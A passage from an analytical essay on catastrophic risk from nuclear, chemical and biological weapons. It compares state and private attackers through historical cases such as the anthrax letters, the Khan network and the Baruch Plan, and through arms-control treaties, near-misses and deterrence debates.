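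Snyder-Beattie is not much reassured that states have usually preferred non-contagious weapons, because the Soviet Union worked on smallpox. But he thinks a government with a contagious weapon would be about as unlikely to use it deliberately as to start a nuclear war. He therefore attributes more than 80% of the risk from states to accidents and unauthorised releases. He acknowledges a strong counterargument, that a government might use its worst biological weapons in the same war as its nuclear ones, when humanity would be least able to cope.

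His argument about non-state attackers relies on a forecast. He agrees that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble, but attributes this mainly to technological limits. He expects that many people and groups would want to use the means if they became widely available.

In terms of the formula, he is predicting that the chance of success will rise and that the chance of trying is already high enough to matter. There is little evidence for the second claim. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Aum as a group that sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction, but its leader's known plans fell well short of that. RISE did want to kill most of humanity, and the Gaia Liberation Front, an environmental group, did too, judging by its published statements. Neither was close to having the means. Aum's failures also suggest that technology was only part of what held private groups back.

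Snyder-Beattie and Montague also disagree about what to do. Snyder-Beattie wants to make it harder for poorly resourced attackers to get dangerous materials, for example by having companies that make DNA to order check what customers are buying. Montague expects such controls to do little good, because any group able to complete the hard step could easily evade them. He would focus instead on intelligence work to find the few large projects that matter.

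### Extrapolating from past death tolls

The 2017 paper tries to compare terrorism with war more formally. In both, most events kill few people and a handful kill enormous numbers, in a pattern close to a power law. If the pattern continues far beyond the largest events so far, we can calculate how often an attack or a war would kill billions.

For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier research, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. The share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is then 5 billion to the power of −0.5, or about 14 in a million. They assumed one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

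For war, the exponent is 0.41, from data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. The estimate assumes that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of such extreme wars, and that a tenth of those biological wars would end in extinction. This gives an annual extinction risk from biological war of 0.5 in a million.

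Terrorism therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the combined risk, close to the share Snyder-Beattie later gave non-state attackers. But this result depends on assuming one attack a year, each killing at least one person, which their own data contradict. Of the 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents they cite from 1972 to 2015, only two appear to have killed anyone. If deadly attacks happen about once every 20 years, the figure for terrorism falls to about 0.07 in a million, and war accounts for nearly 90% of the total.

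The figure for war may instead be too low, for a similar reason. Lists of wars usually leave out conflicts with fewer than 1,000 deaths. If this list does, the same formula understates the largest wars by a factor of about 17.

The paper also mixes deaths with injuries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe Aum's attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, which is true only if the injured count, but then calculate the chance of 5 billion deaths. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 makes an attack that kills 5 billion people about nine times less likely, and a few dozen mostly tiny attacks are not enough data to estimate the exponent that precisely.

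A more serious problem is that the pattern may not hold for much larger attacks. An attack that kills 5 billion people would be a billion times deadlier than one that kills five, and the two would have almost nothing in common. Sarin is not contagious, so past sarin attacks are no evidence of how a contagious disease would spread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their own extrapolation naive and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They suspect that the true risk is higher, because the calculation leaves out future technology.

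Even the division into terrorism and war is uncertain. The only terrorist incident in their data that killed anyone was the anthrax letters, which US investigators traced to a scientist at a government laboratory. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism, argued in CTC Sentinel (2022) that the most significant new risks of biological attack come largely from knowledgeable insiders like him, from groups that hostile states support, and from people who experiment irresponsibly with new biotechnology. If she is right, many future attacks will be hard to classify as either terrorism or war.

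## How much did private actors take from state programmes, and states from private suppliers?

Private actors have seldom got anything useful out of a state weapons programme, though the American anthrax letters, which killed five people, are a probable exception. States have taken far more from private suppliers. For several years Iraq depended on a single Dutch trader for a chemical it needed to make mustard gas, and Pakistan's enrichment programme bought from dozens of foreign firms and middlemen. These transfers make it harder to say how much of the record to attribute to governments, because the answer depends on whether we classify a weapon by where it came from or by who owned it.

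### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases of anthrax between 4 October and 20 November. Eleven people had inhaled the spores, and five of them died. The other eleven had less dangerous skin infections.

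After the FBI had interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses, the Justice Department (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had planned and carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. Investigators thought he wanted to rescue an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for years. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Investigators had earlier spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had also worked at the laboratory. The government paid him millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit.

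Part of the case against Ivins was genetic. The FBI compared the spores in the letters with samples from laboratories around the world and traced them to a flask in his care. The Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the Justice Department's official summary as saying that investigators had "conclusively determined" the source. A scientific panel that reviewed the work at the FBI's request found the evidence less conclusive. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's finding, but investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently in another batch. The panel also noted that someone must have grown new spores after taking a sample from the flask.

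The panel took no position on whether Ivins was guilty, and the Associated Press (2011) noted that the panel didn't contradict the FBI's conclusion. Even a perfect genetic match would have led only to the flask, and other scientists had access to it. The FBI relied on ordinary detective work to rule them out.

If the FBI was right, one man working alone did what Aum Shinrikyo's biologists could not, despite their sect's wealth. He had a dangerous strain, decades of experience and a well-equipped laboratory, and the government had provided most of this. He did it without a weapons programme, since the United States had given up its own in 1969 and his laboratory worked on defence. Even if the FBI was wrong, a government laboratory is a likely source, though researchers elsewhere had the same strain. The panel also recommended re-examining samples from an overseas site, which had given inconsistent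 signs of that strain.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in the Netherlands in the early 1970s with a contractor linked to Urenco, which the British, Dutch and West German governments had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. Urenco used centrifuges, which spin uranium at high speed to separate out the useful kind. Dutch investigators found that Khan had secretly copied blueprints and supplier lists, according to NDTV's *How Pakistan Became World's Only Muslim Nuclear-Powered Nation*. He went home in 1975 and built Pakistan's enrichment plant.

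The lists were valuable because Pakistan could not make many of the parts itself. In *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, which draws on a study he edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Fitzpatrick (2007) says that at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did deals with Khan, and that some were legitimate businesses. Pakistan's government authorised and paid for the purchases for its own programme, so up to this point Khan was working for a state.

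From the late 1980s he also sold. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, warns that the full extent of his dealings is unknown, but RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) describes three customers:

| Customer | What the network supplied | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge drawings and samples, late 1980s | Developed at least ten models of its own and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium |
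| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges and measuring equipment, around 2000 | Appeared to have some 2,000 machines running by 2010 |
| Libya | Much of a plant for 10,000 centrifuges, uranium in the form centrifuges use, and a weapon design | Gave up its programme in December 2003, with much of the equipment barely unpacked |

The Libyan order needed about a million parts, too many to supply from Pakistan's surplus, so the network took over a factory in Malaysia to make many of them. In October 2003 American and Italian officials removed five containers of the factory's products from a ship bound for Tripoli. The CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. American officials put this figure to the Libyans, who said they had thought the price was $200 million.

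As far as anyone knows, the AQ Khan network never sold plutonium or uranium enriched enough for a bomb. Fitzpatrick says it contributed only centrifuge technology and at least one weapon design. Christopher Clary therefore went too far when he wrote, in a master's thesis quoted by the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, that "all of the keys to a nuclear weapon" were outside state control for the first time. All the network's known customers were governments. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* found no evidence that terrorists had benefited from the trade, though some had looked for material and expertise in the 1990s. Libya could not make use of what it had bought, despite having oil money and a decade to work, so a terrorist group would probably have done no better.

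Governments have also spread nuclear weapons more effectively than Khan did. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) counts nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Three of them had received sensitive help from abroad, all of it from governments: France helped Israel, the Soviet Union helped China, and China helped Pakistan. Khan's centrifuges enriched uranium for Pakistan's first weapons, but none of his network's three foreign customers is known to have built its first bomb with uranium enriched that way. North Korea used plutonium from its own reactor for its first test, in 2006.

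#### How much did Pakistan's government know?

Khan gave contradictory accounts of who was responsible for the transfers. In a private letter to his wife in December 2003, which Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012) quotes, he wrote that one general had asked him to send centrifuge drawings and parts to Iran, and that another had taken $3 million from North Korea and then told him to help the country. He added that he "must have got money" for the Iranian deal himself, about $1 million. Two months later he took sole responsibility on television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. He later withdrew the confession.

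None of this is reliable. Khan wrote the letter to protect himself as the authorities closed in, and he confessed while under house arrest. Pakistan's government has always denied authorising any sales, and the Arms Control Association notes that both Pakistan and North Korea denied any transfer between them. An essay published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, found that the evidence fitted neither the theory that the state was behind the sales nor the theory that Khan had abused his independence.

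Fitzpatrick argues that the Pakistani state's involvement varied from deal to deal. He considers it greatest in the purchases for Pakistan's own bomb and least in the sales to Libya, which he regards as almost entirely private. This seems the most plausible reading. The Iranian and North Korean deals involved equipment from a secret Pakistani state laboratory, and it is hard to believe that no senior officer noticed. Most of Libya's parts came from Malaysia through Dubai, so Khan needed much less official help.

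The laws of the time made private sales easier. Fitzpatrick told Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007) that the Khan network had broken no laws in some of the countries it used, and that only a handful of its roughly 40 known members were in prison. Pakistan had prosecuted nobody. According to a passage from his institute's study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, private suppliers emerged partly because governments had tightened controls on transfers between states. If so, some of the private trade replaced help that governments would once have given each other.

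### Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of its weapons scientists earned very little or went unpaid. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to other states or to terrorists. In 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid these scientists to do civilian research.

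The fear was reasonable. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for a study published in 2005, and about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go.

Few former Soviet weapons experts are known to have gone to work abroad, however, and those known to have sought their help were mostly governments. In 1992 Russian officials stopped a group of missile engineers at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Iran approached former Soviet germ scientists during the 1990s and reportedly hired several. Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, spent several years in Iran from the mid-1990s, but he denied helping with weapons. Some scientists could also have advised foreign governments without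 leaving home, which would be much harder to detect.

There is no good evidence that a Soviet weapons scientist gave a terrorist group useful help. A single recruit might not have been enough anyway, since teams held much of the tacit knowledge in these programmes.

The clearest case of a Soviet weapon passing into private hands is the 1995 murder of the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi. He and his secretary died after someone put a nerve agent on his office telephone. Leonid Rink, a chemist at a branch of the state institute that had developed the Novichok agents, told investigators that he had sold some of the poison. A Russian court later convicted one of Kivelidi's business associates of the murder. Unlike Aum, the murderer did not need to know how to make a nerve agent.

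### Iraq's suppliers

Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, near Samarra, was officially a pesticide factory. West German companies helped build its laboratories and bunkers in the early 1980s, and others sold Iraq about 1,000 tons of ingredients for chemical weapons. Pesticide makers use much of the same equipment, so some suppliers may have believed the cover story. The story became much harder to believe after March 1984, when United Nations investigators confirmed that someone had used mustard gas and tabun against Iranian troops.

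Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, started buying for Iraq the following month. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought more than 1,100 tons of a mustard gas ingredient in the United States and Japan by 1988 and shipped it through companies in several countries. He supplied at least 38% of the ingredient Iraq received between 1980 and 1988. Other sellers had withdrawn by the end of 1984, and from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely.

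Dutch courts convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for mustard gas attacks on Iranians and Iraqi Kurds in 1987 and 1988. They acquitted him of aiding genocide because prosecutors could not prove that he shared the intent to commit genocide. The appeal court thought he had acted only for profit and raised his sentence from 15 years to 17. The Supreme Court then took off six months because the case had lasted so long, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

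Iraqi officials ran the plant, filled the bombs and ordered the attacks, so Van Anraat did not develop a weapon. But the appeal court found that Iraq's use of mustard gas in those years depended on his deliveries "to a decisive extent if not totally". We can't know whether Iraq would have found another trader if he had refused, or how soon it could have made the ingredient itself. The other suppliers had withdrawn, which suggests that he would not have been easy to replace.

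### Project Coast's front companies

Project Coast, the South African army's chemical and biological programme, had two main front companies. Delta G Scientific did most of the chemical work and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories most of the biological work. Using front companies helped the army recruit civilian scientists, buy equipment abroad despite sanctions, and deny any connection to the work. The companies also took some commercial contracts, which made them more convincing as private businesses.

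The army funded the companies and decided what they worked on, so they were part of a state programme in all but legal form. DuPont, which ran Hanford for the US government, was much more independent, because it was over a century old and could have refused the job.

The companies became truly private in the early 1990s, when the government wound down the programme and let managers take them over. Several made a lot of money. Some of the programme's germs may also have ended up in private hands. In 2002 Daan Goosen, Roodeplaat's first director, offered the US government a collection of bacteria he had kept, in exchange for $5 million and permission for himself and others to settle in the United States. The FBI rejected the offer.

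### Counting the cases both ways

We can classify a case by its owner (whoever held or used the weapon or ran the programme) or by its source (whoever supplied the material, equipment or skill).

| Case | By owner | By source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters | Private, if the FBI is right | State: an army laboratory |
| Khan's sales to Iran and North Korea | State | Mainly state: Pakistani drawings and machines |
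| Khan's sales to Libya | State | Mixed: Pakistani designs, mostly private manufacture |
| Soviet scientists hired by Iran | State | State |
| Murder of Ivan Kivelidi | Private | State |
| Iraq's mustard gas | State | Mixed: Iraqi plant, foreign builders and traders |
| Project Coast | State | State, though its companies were private on paper |

Researchers disagree about whether a state or a private actor made the nuclear transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig attributes them to Pakistan, acting "with the help of" Khan. MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, treats them as proof that a "non-state actor" could sell a complete nuclear weapons programme. This choice would determine whether a database recorded three more cases of state proliferation or one major private case.

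Classifying weapons by owner alone doesn't show how much private attackers relied on governments. If the spores in the anthrax letters came from an army laboratory, no terrorist in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's data has killed anyone with a germ obtained independently of a state. The record of independent private attackers would then be even weaker than it looks, and a government would have contributed to the only deadly attack in the data.

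The same method hides private help to states. In 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja with several chemical agents. If we attributed all the deaths there to Iraq's suppliers instead of Iraq, the recorded private total would rise from about 600 deaths to between 3,800 and 5,600. But Halabja was not a private attack, since Saddam Hussein's government planned and ordered it.

Classification by source is badly misleading for Zyklon B. It would make private companies responsible for the gas chamber deaths at Auschwitz, which account for most of the deaths in the record. But the SS could have killed without Zyklon B, as it did at Treblinka, where it murdered hundreds of thousands of people with engine exhaust.

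A better test is whether the weapon or attack would have existed without a particular contribution. The makers of Zyklon B matter much less by this test than the state that ran the camps. Ivins could hardly have sent the letters without his laboratory, so most of his capability came from the state. Van Anraat's contribution falls between these two cases. Khan was essential to Libya's centrifuge programme, but his importance to Iran's is less clear because some researchers think a determined government can develop centrifuges without a supplier like him.

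The anthrax letters killed five people, but they matter more for forecasting than that number suggests, because the previous estimates treated states and private actors as separate groups, each with its own chance of success. A government insider belongs to both, because he acts for himself but has skills and materials that most private groups can't get. The number of potential insiders depends largely on how many people governments train and give access to dangerous germs, and the United States greatly expanded its biodefence research after 2001.

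## Has state monopoly made catastrophe less likely or more likely?

The state monopoly on nuclear weapons has probably prevented some private attacks. It has also left nine governments with nuclear arsenals, and the two largest could cause a global catastrophe. Whether that is a good result depends on the alternative. Defenders of the monopoly tend to compare it with a world in which anyone may own a bomb, while critics compare it with a world in which nobody does.

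### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | Who may hold the weapon | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Club of states | Several governments, but no private actors | Nuclear weapons |
| General ban | Nobody | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Single owner | One international body | The Baruch Plan of 1946, which governments never adopted |

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

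In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare these arrangements as possible models for AI. They think a club is the easiest to set up because it suits the most powerful states: its members keep their lead and don't have to open their arsenals to inspectors. Cheating also matters less to them, since the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

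A general ban requires more of the great powers. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find no clear case of a great power giving up the development of a powerful military technology without having a substitute. The great powers accepted the ban on biological weapons because they already had nuclear ones, and British analysts thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The treaty has no inspectors, partly because its members didn't expect a violation to threaten their survival.

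Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit American and Russian sites, and both countries have destroyed their declared stocks. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they add that no arms control treaty since the mid-nineteenth century set verified limits that constrained the major powers. Their narrower claim still holds, because both countries had nuclear weapons to fall back on. For the same reason, the success of the chemical ban is weak evidence about whether a nuclear ban would have worked.

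### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A government committee asked a small group of advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control these weapons. Their proposal became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the officials who led the work.

The advisers rejected a ban that relied on inspectors. The same uranium and many of the same plants can be used for power stations or bombs, so inspectors would constantly have to judge what a government intended. The report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the dangerous plants. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever the uranium was for. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) says the authority would also have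 stayed at the forefront of nuclear research, since an agency that only policed others might not recognise a new threat.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. Baruch kept most of the plan but added punishments for violators that no country could veto. He presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons first, with enforcement measures to follow.

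The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work while its rival was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, but then the United States would have had to disarm before it could check whether anyone was secretly building a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against being outvoted, because most UN members at the time were closer to the United States.

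At the end of December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A press report from the time, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, was much too hopeful in calling the veto over punishments the only major point of difference. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and one of its diplomats had privately told an aide to Baruch that the country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

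American leaders were not very committed either. Truman would not give up the bomb without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build one, and few people expected Stalin to accept Western inspectors. Oppenheimer blamed Soviet non-cooperation for much of the failure, but also thought the United States should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on the United Nations.

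Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure of the talks was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The two governments negotiating already distrusted each other, and one had the weapon while the other was racing to get it. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about negotiating under those conditions than about international ownership in general.

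Even if both sides had agreed, the plan might not have lasted. It relied on uranium being rare, and by the 1950s geologists had found much more of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a smaller role. It inspects nuclear sites but does not own the mines or plants.

### Why a few states might be safer than many private holders

Governments are easier to deter than secret sects, which an enemy may not be able to find. They can also count each other's missiles from satellites, and they usually last long enough for a treaty with them to be worth signing.

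The best evidence that state monopoly has made catastrophe less likely is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The number of nuclear states has also stayed at nine, about half the number President Kennedy feared in 1963. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, which completed the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes that eight countries had declared. This success came from a general ban rather than a state monopoly, but it was easier because governments held the large stocks and inspectors knew where to find them.

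The 81 years without nuclear war are weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. By the rule of three, they exclude only an annual risk above about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would be a 44% chance of going 81 years without nuclear war, and a 63% chance of at least one in the next hundred years.

Both nuclear attacks took place when only one state had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. The history of chemical weapons is similar. Koblentz notes that in every twentieth-century war in which lethal chemical weapons were used, the state that started the war used them first, and several of the targets, such as Ethiopia in 1935, could not respond in kind. These cases suggest that it would be dangerous for only one state to have such weapons. They are not evidence against the international ownership that the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed, because nobody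 has tried it.

It is also unclear how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped keep the number of nuclear states small. The United States protected many of the countries that might have wanted a bomb and pressed others not to build one. Without that protection and pressure, some would probably have ignored the treaty or never signed it.

#### The record of the treaties

| Treaty | Main success | Serious failure | How outsiders learned of it |
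|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Few new nuclear states | Iran's secret nuclear work | An exiled opposition group, in 2002 |
| New START | Limits on American and Russian strategic weapons | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 | Russia announced it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Destruction of declared stocks | Syria hid and used chemical weapons | The attacks, and searches after Assad fell |
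| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly every government has renounced the weapons | The Soviet programme | Defectors |

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from cases like these that an agreement needs strong powers of inspection. Its examples are less encouraging, because inspectors were not the first to discover the violations in Iran or the Soviet Union. But inspectors can find violations, as in 1992, when the IAEA's tests showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Inspections also force a cheating government to build secret sites, which is slow and expensive.

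The IAEA can only report a violation, and any action depends on the Security Council, where the five lawful nuclear states still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The Council did impose sanctions on Iran, and a 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for lifting them. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

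Efforts to make the nuclear states' monopoly acceptable to other countries have sometimes helped more countries get the weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. Summerscales says that this led to weapons programmes in France, India and Pakistan, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty later made them legitimate, though the treaty did that only for France. India illustrates the danger, since the plutonium for its first test in 1974 came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

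### What rivalry between states produced

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. Almost all were American or Soviet. No private actor has had a reason to build that many, because the main use for thousands of warheads is to threaten a rival that also has thousands.

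Each superpower wanted enough weapons to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Once it had them, an extra warhead added little, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why the two countries could later agree on limits. But although each could have destroyed the other in retaliation by the end of the 1960s, the total number of warheads kept rising for more than fifteen years.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 12,187 warheads remained in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired weapons that had not yet been dismantled. The United States and Russia own about 86% of the total, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

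The total number of warheads is still falling because the two countries are dismantling old ones faster than all nine are adding new ones. But the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow and Ban Treaty Gains* (2026).

#### Accidents behind official secrecy

Secrecy has made it hard for the public to judge how safe these weapons are. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. A government engineer later wrote that a single switch had prevented a disaster, but the public could not read his memo until 2013. For decades the Soviet Union hid a 1957 explosion of radioactive waste at its Mayak plutonium works. It also lied about the anthrax leak at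 Sverdlovsk.

A government can hide an accident more easily than a company can, because it can make revealing the accident a crime and it decides whether anyone will investigate.

#### A Soviet submarine, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union withdraw the nuclear missiles it had put there. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers trapped a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, which contained only small explosives, as a signal to surface. The United States had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the message apparently never reached the crew.

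The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside was above 45°C, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced.

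Arkhipov instead placed the most dangerous moment just after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns nearby. Savitsky thought they were attacking and ordered an emergency dive, but Arkhipov realised that the Americans were only signalling. Some other Soviet officers doubted that Savitsky would really have fired. Even if he had, President Kennedy might have held back from a wider nuclear war. But the American public did not learn until 2002, forty years later, how close the two navies may have come.

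#### A false alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the satellites were new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm without being sure it was one. Investigators later concluded that the satellites' sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile flames.

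The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration. He could not launch anything, and the leaders above him might have waited for radar confirmation. However, they would have had very little time, and a confident report from Petrov would have made waiting harder.

Deterrence has not removed the risk of catastrophe, because the outcome in both cases depended on who was on duty. Arkhipov was on B-59 by chance, and Petrov relied on his own judgement instead of the computer in front of him. This weakens the optimistic view that someone stopped the danger both times because the system had several safeguards.

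### After New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, the long-range ones that can reach the other country. From 2011 it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to restart them. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but they could no longer properly check each other's compliance.

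The treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said that sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty ran out he called for a new and better one instead of an extension.

Russia and the United States can both increase their deployed forces without making new warheads. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Russia would mainly put more warheads on each missile, while the United States could load more onto its existing launchers or bring empty ones back into use. The latest figures are from a month before the treaty expired, so the recent rise in usable warheads should not be blamed on its end. Kristensen had already said that the long period of reductions was coming to an end (Federation of American Scientists, 2025).

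### Would more nuclear states make the world safer?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might be a good thing. He thought that governments start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses, and that nuclear weapons make the possible losses so obvious that even a reckless leader becomes cautious. A country does not need thousands of them, he argued, because an attacker can never be certain of destroying every one. Waltz expected new nuclear states to behave much like the old ones, since they would face the same danger.

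Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that the armed forces and other organisations that control nuclear weapons don't behave as a single rational person would. They follow routines, protect their own interests and hide their mistakes. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it is ready. They may leave weapons easy to destroy, which would tempt an enemy to strike first. Sagan and Waltz set out their arguments together in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

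Sagan had studied American accidents and false alarms. On 28 October 1962, the day after the confrontation with B-59, a radar station in New Jersey reported that Cuba had fired a missile at Florida. Someone had been running a training tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. The American military realised the mistake only when nothing exploded. Sagan thought that if this could happen in the richest nuclear state, newer ones were unlikely to do better.

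India and Pakistan have provided the main evidence since both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the fighting killed at least about a thousand soldiers. Sagan could point out that nuclear weapons had not prevented a war, while Waltz could answer that India did not cross the border in return and that the war stayed small. The two countries fought again for four days in May 2025, also without using nuclear weapons.

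Waltz better explains why governments rarely choose nuclear war, while Sagan better explains how one might start without anyone choosing it. A. Q. Khan's sales from a Pakistani state laboratory also support Sagan, whether or not senior officers approved them. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of nuclear states, since nine states make 36 pairs and 20 make 190. Most pairs are not enemies, but each new arsenal also adds guards, officers and computers that can make mistakes.

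Neither man's argument favours private ownership. Waltz expects leaders to be cautious because they fear losing their country, a fear that doesn't apply to a hidden group without one.

### Weapons for individuals and weapons for states

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that almost certainly devastates any civilisation that invents it, unless that civilisation has become much better at preventing harmful acts. By devastation he means something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

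One kind of black ball is a weapon that almost anyone could make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to release nuclear energy using household materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would. A law that reserved the weapon for governments would not stop them unless the police could watch nearly everyone.

Another kind of weapon would tempt powerful states to attack, because whoever struck first could destroy all the enemy's weapons and escape retaliation. Two governments that both wanted peace might still go to war, because each would fear that the other might strike first. Keeping the weapon away from private actors would do nothing to prevent this.

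Nuclear weapons are hard to make because the material is hard to produce, and a first strike would be very risky because submarines are difficult to find. But the incentive to strike first also depends on how warheads are deployed. A missile with several warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, and it is also a more valuable target itself. If Russia and the United States load more warheads onto each land-based missile now that New START has expired, they will slightly increase the reward for firing first.

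Bostrom thinks the first kind would require better policing and the second stronger world government, and he recognises that both could help a tyrant. His hypothesis is very hard to test, because nobody has yet invented a technology that destroys civilisation by default, and nobody can know whether one remains to be discovered. It is more useful as a reminder that a state monopoly addresses only the first problem.

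### Why biological weapons are harder to deter

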